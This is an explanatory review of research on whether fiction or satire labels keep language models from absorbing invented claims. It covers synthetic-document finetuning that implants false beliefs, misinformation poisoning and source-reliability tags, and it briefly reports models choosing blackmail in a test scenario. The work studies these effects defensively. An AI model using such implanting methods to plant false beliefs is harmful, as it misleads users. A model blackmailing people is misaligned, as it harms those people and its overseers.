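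However, the documents need not all be different. Slocum and colleagues cut the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. For plausible claims, the model's belief did not weaken even when it saw 2,000 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once. For one egregious claim, the belief rate fell from 80 to 50 percent. Using more varied kinds of document made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related tasks. A joke that people repeat in almost the same words could therefore lead a model to answer a direct question falsely.

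Counting documents also leaves out how strongly the model learns from each one. Penman's novelists each had only six short texts and 20 training steps, and the model still almost never recognised them as fictional. Those runs used ten times the Sheeran run's learning rate. *Propensities Please* reports that the exact settings matter little as long as the number of tokens per fact and the total movement of the weights stay the same. The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents therefore applies to one training recipe, and there's no simple way to convert it into a number of web pages.

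The documents also have to agree with one another. When Slocum and colleagues revised poor documents in different ways, models believed the claim substantially more if the documents were consistent and stated it directly, while realism mattered much less. Thousands of fan stories about a singer may invent thousands of incompatible love affairs, so they teach a model much less about any one affair than the same number of documents about a single affair would. A satirical quotation that spreads unchanged is more like the documents in the experiments.

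A dose of false content large enough to make a model answer direct questions falsely may still have a limited effect elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on unlabelled false content at a dose of 1,000. The models then chose the false answer to direct questions 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a game where the right move depended on the same facts, they made the choices that matched the false content only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true content. Slocum and colleagues found a broader effect with their richer documents. The narrower effect would not help Senator Quist much, since a user who asks about her directly would still get the joke as fact.

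Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real misinformation, from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models repeated the claim that people had been arrested for arson even when they failed to reproduce the posts' inflated number of arrests. A fiction label might be lost in the same way as that number, though these posts had no such label.

### Why finetuning may differ from pretraining

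The most important objection is that Slocum and colleagues added their documents after all the model's other training, so the false claim was the last thing it learned. Models usually train on real satire during pretraining, the long first stage, in which they learn from a huge mixture of text. A great deal of other training follows, including post-training, in which developers use example conversations and feedback to make the model a useful assistant.

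Training a finished chatbot on documents also damages it. In Højmark and Scheurer's experience, between 2 and 10 percent of answers from gpt-oss-120b trained this way could trail off into random tokens or text resembling web pages. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) describe a more relevant kind of damage, which they call "reality drift", in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They finetuned the chat version of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents describing various hidden behaviours of a model, then asked it whether unrelated things were real. On average, it gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent before training. For the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, the figure rose from 3 to 53 percent.

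The warnings may have failed because finetuning weakened the models' ability to recognize fiction, rather than because of how models normally learn from text. This problem may be smaller in the Llama experiments, which include the meaningless tag described earlier by default. When Nutter and colleagues tried a tag of this kind, average belief in famous fictional entities fell from 51.7 to 25.7 percent. Penman does not describe using one, and Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning Qwen3-8B, the model Penman used, on a single false claim without a tag weakened its ability to tell real entities from invented ones. This weakening presumably affected Penman's labelled and unlabelled runs similarly, which makes the comparison between them fair, but a model without it might have made better use of the label.

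To test the effect of introducing the documents earlier, Nutter and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-14B that had only been pretrained. They trained all of its weights on a mixture of synthetic documents and ordinary web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The resulting model gave the invented entities in the documents a 94 to 95 percent chance of being real, compared with 53 percent for a control model trained only on web text in the earlier stage. It rated made-up entities that were not in the documents only 5 points higher than the control did, so there was almost no reality drift. This suggests that absorption doesn't depend on damaging a finished chatbot or on training small adapters.

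But the documents in that experiment had no labels, and the post-training was a fraction of what a commercial model receives. More post-training could weaken what came before. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some effects persisting and others tending to disappear during training in reasoning. Nutter and colleagues found that a 120-billion-weight model, which other researchers had trained on documents about good values, lost much of the effect. In a scenario that tempts models to blackmail someone, it never did so before post-training, but it did 31.5 percent of the time after the next stage of training, close to the control's 37 percent. Values may be easier to overwrite than facts. A commenter on Højmark and Scheurer's post reports that a model of the same size still acted on implanted knowledge after later training on example answers.

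Forgetting begins during pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a controlled run of the open model OLMo 2, in which the researchers inserted single copies of documents at known points. When they followed each document from one saved version of the model to the next, they found that later training had overwritten most of its trace. Comparing early and late documents only at the end of the run would have missed this forgetting over 45 billion tokens. The two groups were about equally detectable by then, because the late documents had arrived when the learning rate was low and had left a weaker trace to begin with.

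If the corpus contains only one copy of the Quist article, the model therefore most likely learns neither the label nor the claim. The finetuning results are more relevant to invented claims that recur throughout the corpus, because the model keeps seeing new copies as the effect of earlier ones fades.

No one appears to have published the direct test, which is to pretrain a model on false claims with and without fiction labels. The closest experiment is the one by Gao and colleagues on web addresses. It suggests that labels have more influence in pretraining than in finetuning, but it probably overstates the effect, and the addresses did not mark anything as false.

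*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) offers a technique for testing this directly. It inserted passages about realistic but fictional entities into pretraining and tracked how the probability of the relevant facts changed after each step. A version for satire could put the heading "Satire" on half of the passages and vary how often each one appears. It would also have to post-train the model before asking about the claims, because people who ask about Senator Quist are using a post-trained chatbot.

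## When does a label change what a model learns, and why?

Explicit warnings did little in the finetuning experiments, even though the models could read them well. In another experiment, however, meaningless labels led a model to learn less from one source than from another. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024; first released in 2023) found that ordinary training can teach a model which kinds of text to learn from more strongly. The paper introduced this idea and called it *implicit meta-learning*. It motivates the idea by comparing Wikipedia with the message board 4chan. A Wikipedia article helps predict many other texts, which a 4chan post usually doesn't, so a model that learned more from Wikipedia would become better at prediction overall.

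### Cleopatra under an alias

The experiment uses 4,000 famous people. Each has a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and six questions about basic facts such as nationality and occupation. The questions mention only the alias. For example, one question is what xyz did, and the answer is "Queen". A separate text, the definition, states who xyz is. It appears in the paper as "Define xyz Cleopatra", but in the training data a random string of six characters replaces the word "Define". The model may already know what "define" means, but it can learn a meaning for the random string only during the experiment.

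Two of these strings serve as tags, one reliable and one unreliable. In the first stage, the model trains on definitions and questions about roughly 1,000 people per tag. Definitions with the reliable tag are always right, so if one identifies "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fit Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag are always wrong. One might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers about abc describe someone who lived in the UK. Definitions and questions are separate documents, and nothing in the data explains the tags. The model can learn which tag is reliable only because the reliable definitions help it predict the answers and the unreliable ones don't.

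In the second stage, the model trains on definitions of new aliases for about 320 new people per tag, this time without any questions. All the definitions are correct, including those with the unreliable tag. The researchers then ask the model about the new aliases. If the tags made no difference to learning, the model would do equally well on the aliases from both tags.

The model did better on the group with the reliable tag. The main model was Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people. During training, the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. In the notation used for the Quist article, P(A | L) was the same for the two tags but P(C | Q) differed, and the only possible cause was what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage.

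The researchers also asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?" The model got fewer of these questions right, but the gap between the tags was larger.

The second stage included a third tag that the model had never seen before, and the model learned definitions with that tag better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained on all the data in a single run instead of two stages, the model learned definitions with the reliable tag better. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to distrust a source than that it can learn to trust one. Distrust matters more for satire, because most text on the web has no mark of reliability and the question is whether a model learns less from a page headed "Satire" than from an ordinary page. The model learned definitions with the unreliable tag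 less well than those with the unfamiliar tag, which is consistent with such an effect.

### What strengthens the effect

A tag's effect depends on how consistently it appears with true or false statements. When each tag was right half the time, the tags did not affect what the model learned. When the tags were right for 95 percent of people, they outweighed even direct evidence. The model learned the few wrong definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than the few right ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen question-and-answer pairs that contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. By analogy, a model that had learned to discount reports in the Capitol Gull would also discount an occasional true one, and it would accept an occasional made-up one in a newspaper it had learned to treat as reliable.

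The tag's position matters too. In the standard order, the tag comes first and the person's name last. When the tag came at the end instead, the effect disappeared on the direct question and weakened on the others. We would expect this if a disclaimer at the foot of a page comes too late to influence how the model learns the text above it.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable in the Pythia model with one billion weights. This may be partly because larger models know more, since a model must know something about Socrates to notice that the answers about abc don't fit him. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, but the results for T5, which has a different architecture, are hard to interpret. A tiny model trained from scratch on a number game showed a weak version, so the effect can arise without earlier training on web text.

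In another variant, an image classifier learned aliases made of handwritten digits. The effect appeared only with at least 50 pairs of alias and answer, and it grew as the researchers added more. A label seems to need a record of being reliable or unreliable across many separate claims. The disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues tested had no such record, because all 40,000 documents in a run concerned the same claim.

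The model did not fully learn to ignore the wrong definitions, even though the training data contradicted each one with five question-and-answer pairs, repeated 20 times. After the first stage, it answered questions about aliases with wrong definitions slightly worse than questions about aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that seeing an alias next to a name is enough for the model to link them to some extent.

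They also tried ordinary words in place of random strings. They skipped the first stage and trained the model on definitions that said an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. The word "not" had a limited effect. Direct questions about who the alias stood for showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements, but indirect questions, such as which country the person lived in, showed no difference.

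### How a tag could change learning

The direction in which a training document moves the model's weights is its gradient. Call it g_A for a definition, and let g_C be the gradient for the correct answer to a question about the same alias. For the simplest training method, with step size η, one step on the definition changes the answer's probability by approximately

change in log P(C | Q) ≈ η × (g_A · g_C)

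The product in brackets is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. It is zero when they are at right angles, and the model can then learn the definition perfectly without getting any better at answering the question.

After the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between a definition's gradient and the gradients of its questions, using people from the second stage whose aliases the model had not yet been trained on. The angle was smaller when the definition had the reliable tag in front. The first stage had evidently changed the weights so that learning a reliably tagged definition also teaches the model the answers.

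It is unclear why training arrives at such weights. One hypothesis is that training on small random batches favours weights that different batches would change in similar directions. Consistent with this, the effect weakened as batch size increased and practically disappeared when a single batch contained the whole training set. But the model's general performance also fell, so the test doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is right.

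The model might also store where it read something and use that information when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias. In the standard word order, the probe couldn't identify which tag the definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the finding depends on the format. Still, in the standard order, the tags had a clear effect even though the probe found no sign that the model had stored them.

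This matters for Senator Quist because a model could learn to discount the Capitol Gull without being able to attribute anything to it. The model would be less likely to repeat the joke as fact, but it might be unable to tell a user where the line about lifting bills came from. Recognising the quotation as satire requires more than learning to discount its source.

### Two news sources that disagree

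Berglund and colleagues tested source reliability differently in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source. To make TechNews 90 percent reliable, for example, they had these descriptions agree with TechNews for 90 percent of the 40 chatbots and with BusinessNews for the rest. They then finetuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

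| Reliability of TechNews | Share of answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.98 |
| 90 percent | 1.00 |
| 75 percent | 0.92 |
| 50 percent | 0.60 |

The model followed the more reliable source almost every time, even when that source was right only three times in four. This effect was much stronger than the one with the aliases, but the task was also easier, because the model always had a competing answer and only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked the model to behave like the chatbot the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

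For a model to learn the meaning of "Satire" the same way from a web corpus, other documents would regularly have to contradict satirical articles, as the unattributed descriptions contradicted BusinessNews. Serious newspapers confirm one another all the time, but most satire is never contradicted. For example, hardly anyone would publish a report that Quist did not say she votes only on bills she can lift. A model may therefore have plenty of evidence that news helps predict other texts and much less evidence that satire is misleading.

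Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) later found that putting a fixed string in front of useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them, a result that Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss. Usefulness depended on how often documents covered a subject, and no document had to be false.

### Credible names made little difference

If models learn which sources to trust, they should already have learned a good deal from pretraining, where famous universities and established newspapers appear millions of times. Slocum and colleagues tested this with the synthetic documents they used to implant false claims. These documents often cite invented authorities. For example, the background for the claim that traders unconsciously follow Fibonacci numbers credits the discovery to a fictional researcher named Elena Marconi.

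The researchers had Claude write three versions of the documents, changing as little else as possible. One replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another used believable invented ones throughout, and the third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. Models trained on these versions believed the claims about equally strongly.

Only the wording had any effect. When Claude replaced technical language with everyday terms, belief fell on some of the tests, most of all when the model had to compare full descriptions of the true and false versions of events. Slocum and colleagues caution that the revision often made the documents more generic as well. They also note that the descriptions in the test were highly technical, so the model may just have found those descriptions less familiar.

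A source had less chance to affect what the model learned in the credibility test than in the implicit meta-learning experiment, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the implicit meta-learning experiment, each alias had a single three-part definition, which the model saw ten times in the second stage. In the credibility test, each claim had 40,000 documents that all agreed. Belief in plausible claims was already high with 10,000 documents, so even a model that learned only half as much from an unknown institute as from a famous one would have ended up believing them. A fairer test would repeat the comparison with a few thousand documents, the range in which belief usually begins to form.

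Another difference is that the chatbot experiment trained the model on two contradictory sources in one run, whereas nothing in the credibility test's finetuning data contradicted the claim, whichever names the documents cited. A source's credibility might matter a good deal when the training data contains two conflicting accounts of Quist's views, and very little when the only account is a joke.

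### Training a model to pretend

The most effective label in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues was an instruction to pretend. They trained Llama on synthetic conversations in which the assistant treated a false claim as true. Each conversation began with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) that set out the false facts, identified them as false, and told the model to pretend they were true while talking to the user. After training, the researchers removed the prompt and asked their usual questions. The model no longer answered as if the claims were true, even the plausible ones for which every disclaimer had failed.

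They then put a similar instruction at the top of synthetic documents, asking the model to pretend for the sake of the document. This kept the model from believing the egregious claims and considerably reduced belief on the test that compares the two versions of events. Some belief in the more plausible claims remained.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction diverts what the model learns into a part of it that handles role-play, leaving the assistant's ordinary, truthful behaviour unchanged. In a chat, the model has an obvious role as an assistant who is pretending. A document has no such speaker, which might be why the same instruction only partly worked there.

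But the successful prompt both assigned the model a part to play and supplied the false facts. Supplying the facts could reduce learning by itself, because training changes a model less when its prediction is already close to correct. For a single token with probability p, the push towards that token is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives the token "450" in a baking answer a probability of 0.3, the push is 0.7. If the prompt has already mentioned 450°F, the model can copy it, and the probability might be 0.95. The push is then 0.05, one-fourteenth as strong, so training does little to make the model store the claim.

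### Four explanations

There are at least four explanations for why some labels work and others fail. They lead to different predictions, and more than one could be partly right.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The label is short beside the text it governs | Longer labels, or the same label on shorter texts, work better |
| The label helps little in predicting the text | A label that gives away the content works better than one that only calls it false |
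| The label has not proved informative before | A meaningless tag with a track record works better than an explicit warning without one |
| The model learns role-play as a separate character | A label that changes who is speaking works, and one that only comments on the text fails |

Penman suggests that a label may have little effect because it is short compared with the rest of the document. This fits the alias experiment, in which the tag was one of only three parts, but it fits little of the other evidence. Slocum and colleagues found that a disclaimer of several sentences worked no better on plausible claims than a single line. In Penman's tests, each document had a label at both ends, and one of these labels was about 65 words long. For the invented novelists, the text between the labels was only a paragraph, so if their labels were of similar length, they made up a large part of the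 document. The model still almost never treated the novelists as fictional.

A label that says "false" does little to help a model predict the text it labels. Suppose the heading "Satire" makes the whole Quist article 50 times more probable. That reduces the article's total loss by the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. If the article has 500 tokens with an average loss of 2.5, its total loss is 1,250, so the heading removes about 0.3 percent of it. The model can reduce the rest only by learning how such articles go and what this one says about Quist, and it can do that without linking the claims about Quist to the heading.

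Results with more informative labels fit this account. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, a tag before each document stated the claim, and at a low learning rate the model kept the claim tied to the tag. Slocum and colleagues' result with a meaningless tag also fits. So many of their documents dealt with the implanted claim that the model could reduce its loss by becoming more likely to bring it up in general. The tag was a good predictor of when the subject would come up, and the model learned to raise it mainly after the tag. But the tag carried no information about whether the claim was true, and it hardly changed the model's belief in the claim. A model seems to tie to a label only the part of what it learns that the label helps to predict.

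The longer disclaimer is a problem for this explanation because it summarized the invented world, revealing much of the content, and still failed to prevent belief in plausible claims. Perhaps the model learned the claims from the summary. That would happen if the model was trained to predict the summary's words, but not if they were in a system prompt excluded from the loss. This difference in training could also explain why pretending worked better in chats than in documents, without any appeal to characters. Repeating the tests with the opening text always excluded from the loss would help separate these possibilities.

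The track-record explanation fits the alias and chatbot experiments best, since both gave the model direct evidence about which source was reliable. It also explains why the warning about "Makebelievistan" failed, since that word has no history in the training data. If it is right, models should respond better to "Satire", or to the name of a well-known parody site, than to an invented disclaimer, and better still if other documents often contradict what appears under that label or on that site. The credibility test counts against this explanation, because famous institutions do have a history, but the test used 40,000 documents that all agreed, which may have hidden any difference.

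The persona account starts with pretraining. As Anthropic describes it, a model learns to continue books, news articles, code and forum conversations, so it has to imitate many kinds of writer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* cites Joshi, Rando and colleagues' *Personas as a way to model truthfulness in language models* (2024) for the idea that truthful answers go with certain personas, which a model can recognise from their vocabulary. On this view, formal, encyclopedic prose is associated with a more truthful persona than the casual tone of social media.

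A model playing a persona can also say things it would otherwise reject. In an example from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. The role may change only what the model says, or it may also change what the model internally represents as true. The explanation depends on the change being at least partly limited to what the model says, because if playing a character changed what the model represented as true in general, training it to pretend would leave it with false beliefs.

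The pretend experiment fits this explanation well. The failure of the disclaimers, including those in chats, fits too, because a warning that a text is false doesn't change who is speaking in it. The modest effect of everyday language is at least compatible, since it changes the style by which a model might recognise a reliable writer, while a different name in the same technical prose does not. But the explanation doesn't define in advance what counts as a separate character, so one can always account for a label's success or failure afterwards by saying that it did or didn't create one.

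If the persona account is right, models are especially likely to learn deadpan satire as fact. The Capitol Gull writes like a news agency, so the model would attach what it learns from the articles to the persona it uses for factual answers. A short story about Quist with an obviously literary narrator would be easier to keep separate from that persona. None of these experiments compared the two styles using the same claim, which would be a simple way to test the idea.

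### How models come to encode truth

Work on how models represent truth suggests another reason why labels fail with plausible claims. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* starts from the hypothesis that false statements tend to occur together. If they do, a model benefits from recognizing that a text is unreliable, as in the paper's toy case. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1 percent of the events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect evidence at best, because such annotations mark events that the article itself reports as not having happened.

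The paper then examines how a very small model detects a false statement. The model has memorised an answer for each subject, such as Paris for the capital of France. When it reads a statement, it in effect adds a vector for the remembered answer and subtracts one for the answer in the text. Suppose the two vectors have strengths β₁ and β₂, and that different answers are at right angles. The squared length of the result is

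(β₁ − β₂)² if the answers match, and β₁² + β₂² if they differ

A true statement therefore leaves a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which amplifies whatever else the shorter vector contains, including the model's prediction of the next answer. As a result, the model predicts more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

This comparison only works if the model has stored an answer. It can detect that "the capital of France is Rome" is false, but it has no stored fact about how Senator Quist chooses which bills to vote on. If larger models rely on a similar comparison, the Quist article would produce no mismatch, and the heading would be the only sign that anything was wrong. That would explain why disclaimers helped with gravity but not with plausible events, since they would have reinforced a mismatch the model could already detect.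 Slocum and colleagues report a related pattern across their 24 claims. Training implanted a false answer more firmly when the original model had assigned it a higher probability, and that probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation on most tests. Penman's result for Ed Sheeran still doesn't fit, because the label made no difference even though the story was implausible.

Small models also memorise statements well before they learn to separate true ones from false ones. In a small model trained on texts that were 99 percent truthful, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches, but the separation appeared only after about 7,500, when the model had seen around a million examples. When every text was truthful, the separation never appeared. Small models trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases. These numbers don't transfer to a commercial model, but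 the order might. A model could then learn what a new satirical site says about Quist well before it learns that the site is satirical.

The clearest evidence from a full-sized model concerns how it processes text in a prompt. Researchers gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak and let it complete the last one. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. The model's internal activity separated true from false statements with more than 95 percent accuracy, and pushing that activity towards "true" tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. So the model represents whether the preceding text is reliable, and this influences its next prediction. The experiment did not train the model on those sentences, so it leaves open whether the same signal affects what the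 weights retain.

In the small model, "true" means only the answer that the training data gives most often for a subject. If retellings of the joke outnumber serious reports of how Quist decides her votes, a model that tracks truth in this way would treat the joke as true and the serious reports as errors.

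## Why are real people a harder case than invented characters?

A fiction label can apply to an entity or to a single claim. Sherlock Holmes is fictional in every text that mentions him, so a model that has learned this entity label can treat all the stories about him correctly. A singer in a fan story is real, and her band and last tour may be too, but the love affair is invented. The model therefore needs a claim label that marks the affair as fiction without affecting the other facts it has learned about her.

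During training, a model can learn that a character is invented much more easily than it can learn that a particular claim about a real person is invented. The name "Sherlock Holmes" itself labels a story as fiction, and programs that extract text from web pages don't remove it. Encyclopedia entries, reviews and lists of famous detectives also repeat that Holmes is a character. A label on an invented claim about a real singer appears at most once in each copy of the claim, and each new invention about that singer needs its own label.

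Holmes's name also helps when a user asks a question. Anyone who asks where Holmes lives wants an answer from the stories, so "221B Baker Street" is correct. But Senator Quist's name mostly appears in news reports and official records, so a question about her leads the model to answer as if from those sources, even if some of what it learned about her came from a joke.

### Is it real or fictional?

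Two groups of researchers have tested how well models handle entity labels. Sutradhar and Roger gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Is Sherlock Holmes real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The test used two sets of 24 pairs, each pair matching a fictional entity with a real one of the same type. One set used famous fiction, pairing Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle and Darth Vader with the actor Alec Guinness. The other used names made up for the test, such as the painter Colette Aubrimon, who was paired with the real painter Artemisia Gentileschi. The test averaged p over three wordings and three system prompts. The final score is the average p for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model does not distinguish the two groups.

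The original model scored 0.992 on famous fiction and 0.938 on the made-up names. The researchers then finetuned 25 copies of it, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. The average score fell only to 0.925 on famous fiction, but to 0.620 on the made-up names.

Nutter and colleagues, who devised this kind of test, used 146 entities: 50 real, 49 from well-known fiction and 47 made up. These included AI systems, companies, places, objects and people, such as Marie Curie, Harry Potter and the made-up Ilse Vantreave. The models were trained on the synthetic documents about hidden behaviours described earlier. The table gives the average probability of "real" before and after training. The figures from Nutter and colleagues cover 40 entities of each class.

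| Probability of "real" (percent) | Real | Famous fiction | Made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before, from Sutradhar and Roger | 95–99 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after | 96–99 | 6 | 34 |
| Qwen3-14B before, from Nutter and colleagues | 91 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B after | 92 | 53 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B before, from Nutter and colleagues | 92 | 8 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B after | 93 | 45 | 71 |

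All three models became more likely to accept invented things, while their confidence in real things hardly changed. The two groups used different documents and wordings, so the larger effect in the lower rows doesn't necessarily mean that bigger models are more susceptible.

The figures for famous fiction probably overstate the damage. For most of the wordings Nutter and colleagues used, the two answers they compared typically made up less than 5 percent of the model's total probability. They therefore also let the models reply freely and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each reply stated that the thing existed. By this measure, the trained Qwen model treated famous fiction as real 30 percent of the time instead of 53, but it still treated made-up names as real 58 percent of the time. For Llama the figures were 18 and 65 percent, although only about a third of its replies about made-up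 names were clear either way.

The scores before training are also somewhat inflated. Nutter and colleagues kept only seven of 15 candidate wordings because the others separated real from fictional things poorly. One rejected wording, "Is Harry Potter a character or thing from fiction, or from the real world?", produced a gap of only about 5 percentage points between the real and fictional entities they tried. They also dropped five entities that the original Llama misjudged, four of them fictional.

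So an invented character is protected only if it is well known as fictional. This agrees with Penman's result for the invented novelists, whom the finetuned model almost never identified as fictional, despite the labels.

Familiar fiction also interferes less than newly invented claims with what a model accepts as true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements, such as that Surat is in India, were correct. They then put 100 other statements in front of the question. Some came from familiar fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented words, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The invented statements generally made models abandon more of the true statements they had accepted before, often over half. This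 experiment changed only the prompt, so it is indirect evidence about training. Fiction about a real person falls between the two kinds of statement, because the name is familiar but the claim is new.

### What the entity tests miss

None of these tests covers invented claims about real people. Princess Diana is on both groups' lists of real entities. A model that had learned an invented scene from a television drama about her as fact would still get full marks for correctly calling her real.

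Sutradhar and Roger gave a finetuned model a tag containing the false claim that the actor Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026 to concentrate on his pottery business in Maine. When a user asked about his upcoming films, the model said he had none and added that the business was called Hanks Pottery and was in Waldoboro. The transcript shows that an invented claim can change a model's answer to an ordinary question about a real person and lead it to invent more details. An entity test would not catch the false claim, because Tom Hanks is real. The transcript doesn't show how often this happens, since the claim was in the prompt and the researchers chose the transcript from cases where the model had accepted it.

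When Slocum and colleagues changed the names in their synthetic documents, the model's belief hardly changed. But they mostly varied who vouched for a claim rather than its subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model absorbs a story more easily when it is about Ed Sheeran than when it is about an invented singer.

### How plausible the claim was beforehand

A claim's label seems to matter most when nothing else about the claim looks wrong, so the claim's plausibility is important. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility in two ways for the 24 false claims they implanted in Llama. They asked the original model to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true). They also gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false answer. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to see how well each measure predicted belief after training.

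The model's own ratings predicted belief only weakly, which suggests that asking a model to rate the plausibility of claims is a poor way to find the ones it is likely to believe. The log-probabilities did much better, with an r squared near 0.6 on most tests (the 60 percent of the variation mentioned earlier). That figure is uncertain because there were only 24 claims. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, the 95 percent range for r squared is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The claims also differ in subject and date, so plausibility may partly reflect something else, such as how much text in the original training data contradicted them.

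Slocum and colleagues did not test jokes, so the consequences for satire have to be inferred. Suppose the Capitol Gull's article also reports that Senator Quist lifted a 4,000-page budget over her head and threw it into the public gallery, and mentions further down that she reads bills on the train home. Both claims are invented. Suppose also that the model initially gives the first claim a probability of 0.001 and the second a probability of 0.2, and that training adds 4 to the log-odds of each, ln(p / (1 − p)). The probability of the first claim rises to about 0.05, and that of the second to about 0.93.

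Real training wouldn't add the same amount to both, since it changes the model more when the model had given the text a low probability. This would narrow the gap, but the pattern across the 24 claims suggests that the starting point still matters. If so, the model is least likely to believe the joke from which human readers can tell that the article is satire, and more likely to believe the dull details around it, such as the train or the name of an aide. A fan story contains many such details, and a user would have little reason to doubt any of them. The disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues tested also failed on plausible claims, so explicit warnings may be least effective for these plausible details, where they're most needed.

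In Penman's test, the small model usually failed to reject a story about Ed Sheeran winning at the Olympics, so it is risky to rely on a story's absurdity to keep a model from learning it as fact.

Quotations pose another problem because the multiple-choice measure compares a false answer with a true one. The claim about gravity has an obvious true answer, but an invented quotation usually has no true counterpart. Quist may never have said anything about how heavy a bill should be, so the joke contradicts nothing in the record. The closest equivalents among the 24 claims are those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The original Llama declined to answer half of the open questions about these events as too recent, while the finetuned models declined only 20 percent. A model trained on the joke might likewise stop answering that it doesn't know.

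### Celebrities and private people

We can also only infer whether fame protects someone. Celebrities have more real reporting about them to compete with an invented claim, but also more fiction. Suppose a singer appears in 100,000 training documents, and 1,000 of them (1 percent) are fan stories that mostly invent different things. A dentist appears in only 20, but two of them (10 percent) are parody posts that repeat the same joke, and none of the others contradict it.

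But two posts are far fewer than the thousands of documents used in the finetuning experiments, and the model has probably forgotten them by the end of training. The person most at risk may be someone between these extremes, such as a local politician with little press coverage who is the subject of one widely repeated joke. Wide coverage doesn't guarantee protection either. The golfer Dustin Johnson's move to LIV Golf was in the news before Llama's cutoff, yet finetuning still easily implanted claims of this type.

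A model may also make up answers about private people when no fiction about them is involved. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A simple classifier used the model's internal activity to tell real names from invented ones without error. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things. When the researchers pushed its activity along the direction that separated the two groups, it made up even more.

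One component of the model also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the signal tracks how familiar something is to the model rather than whether it exists. If this holds for people, an obscure dentist would produce a signal somewhat like that of an invented one, and the model might answer anyway. The model may therefore have made up a false statement about a private person, or confused them with someone of the same name, rather than drawn on fiction. For a celebrity, the signal would correctly indicate a familiar name, but not whether a particular story is true.

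### Misquotations and invented scenes

People also mistake satire for fact. In a 2008 sketch on *Saturday Night Live*, the comedian Tina Fey played the vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin and said, "I can see Russia from my house." Many people came to remember the line as Palin's. Palin had said that you can see Russia from an island in Alaska, so the exaggeration was small enough to believe.

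TruthfulQA, a benchmark Lin and colleagues published in 2022, includes misquotations among its questions about popular misconceptions. According to *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), its main finding was that models often gave false answers, particularly on subjects where misconceptions are common. Those models are now several generations old. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a model learned a misquotation from satire or from people who repeated it in good faith.

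In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of genuine quotations and asked who had written or said each one, without letting them search for the answer. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right person only about a quarter of the time, and at least six of the other models did so less than 10 percent of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, which the researchers estimated from the number of Google results for the name.

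The models answered even less often when the researchers asked about a quotation's context instead of its author. On the set balanced by race and gender, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 27 to 13 percent. It gave no name for 47 to 64 percent of the quotations, depending on the author's race and gender. Models evidently learn many quotations without reliably learning who said them.

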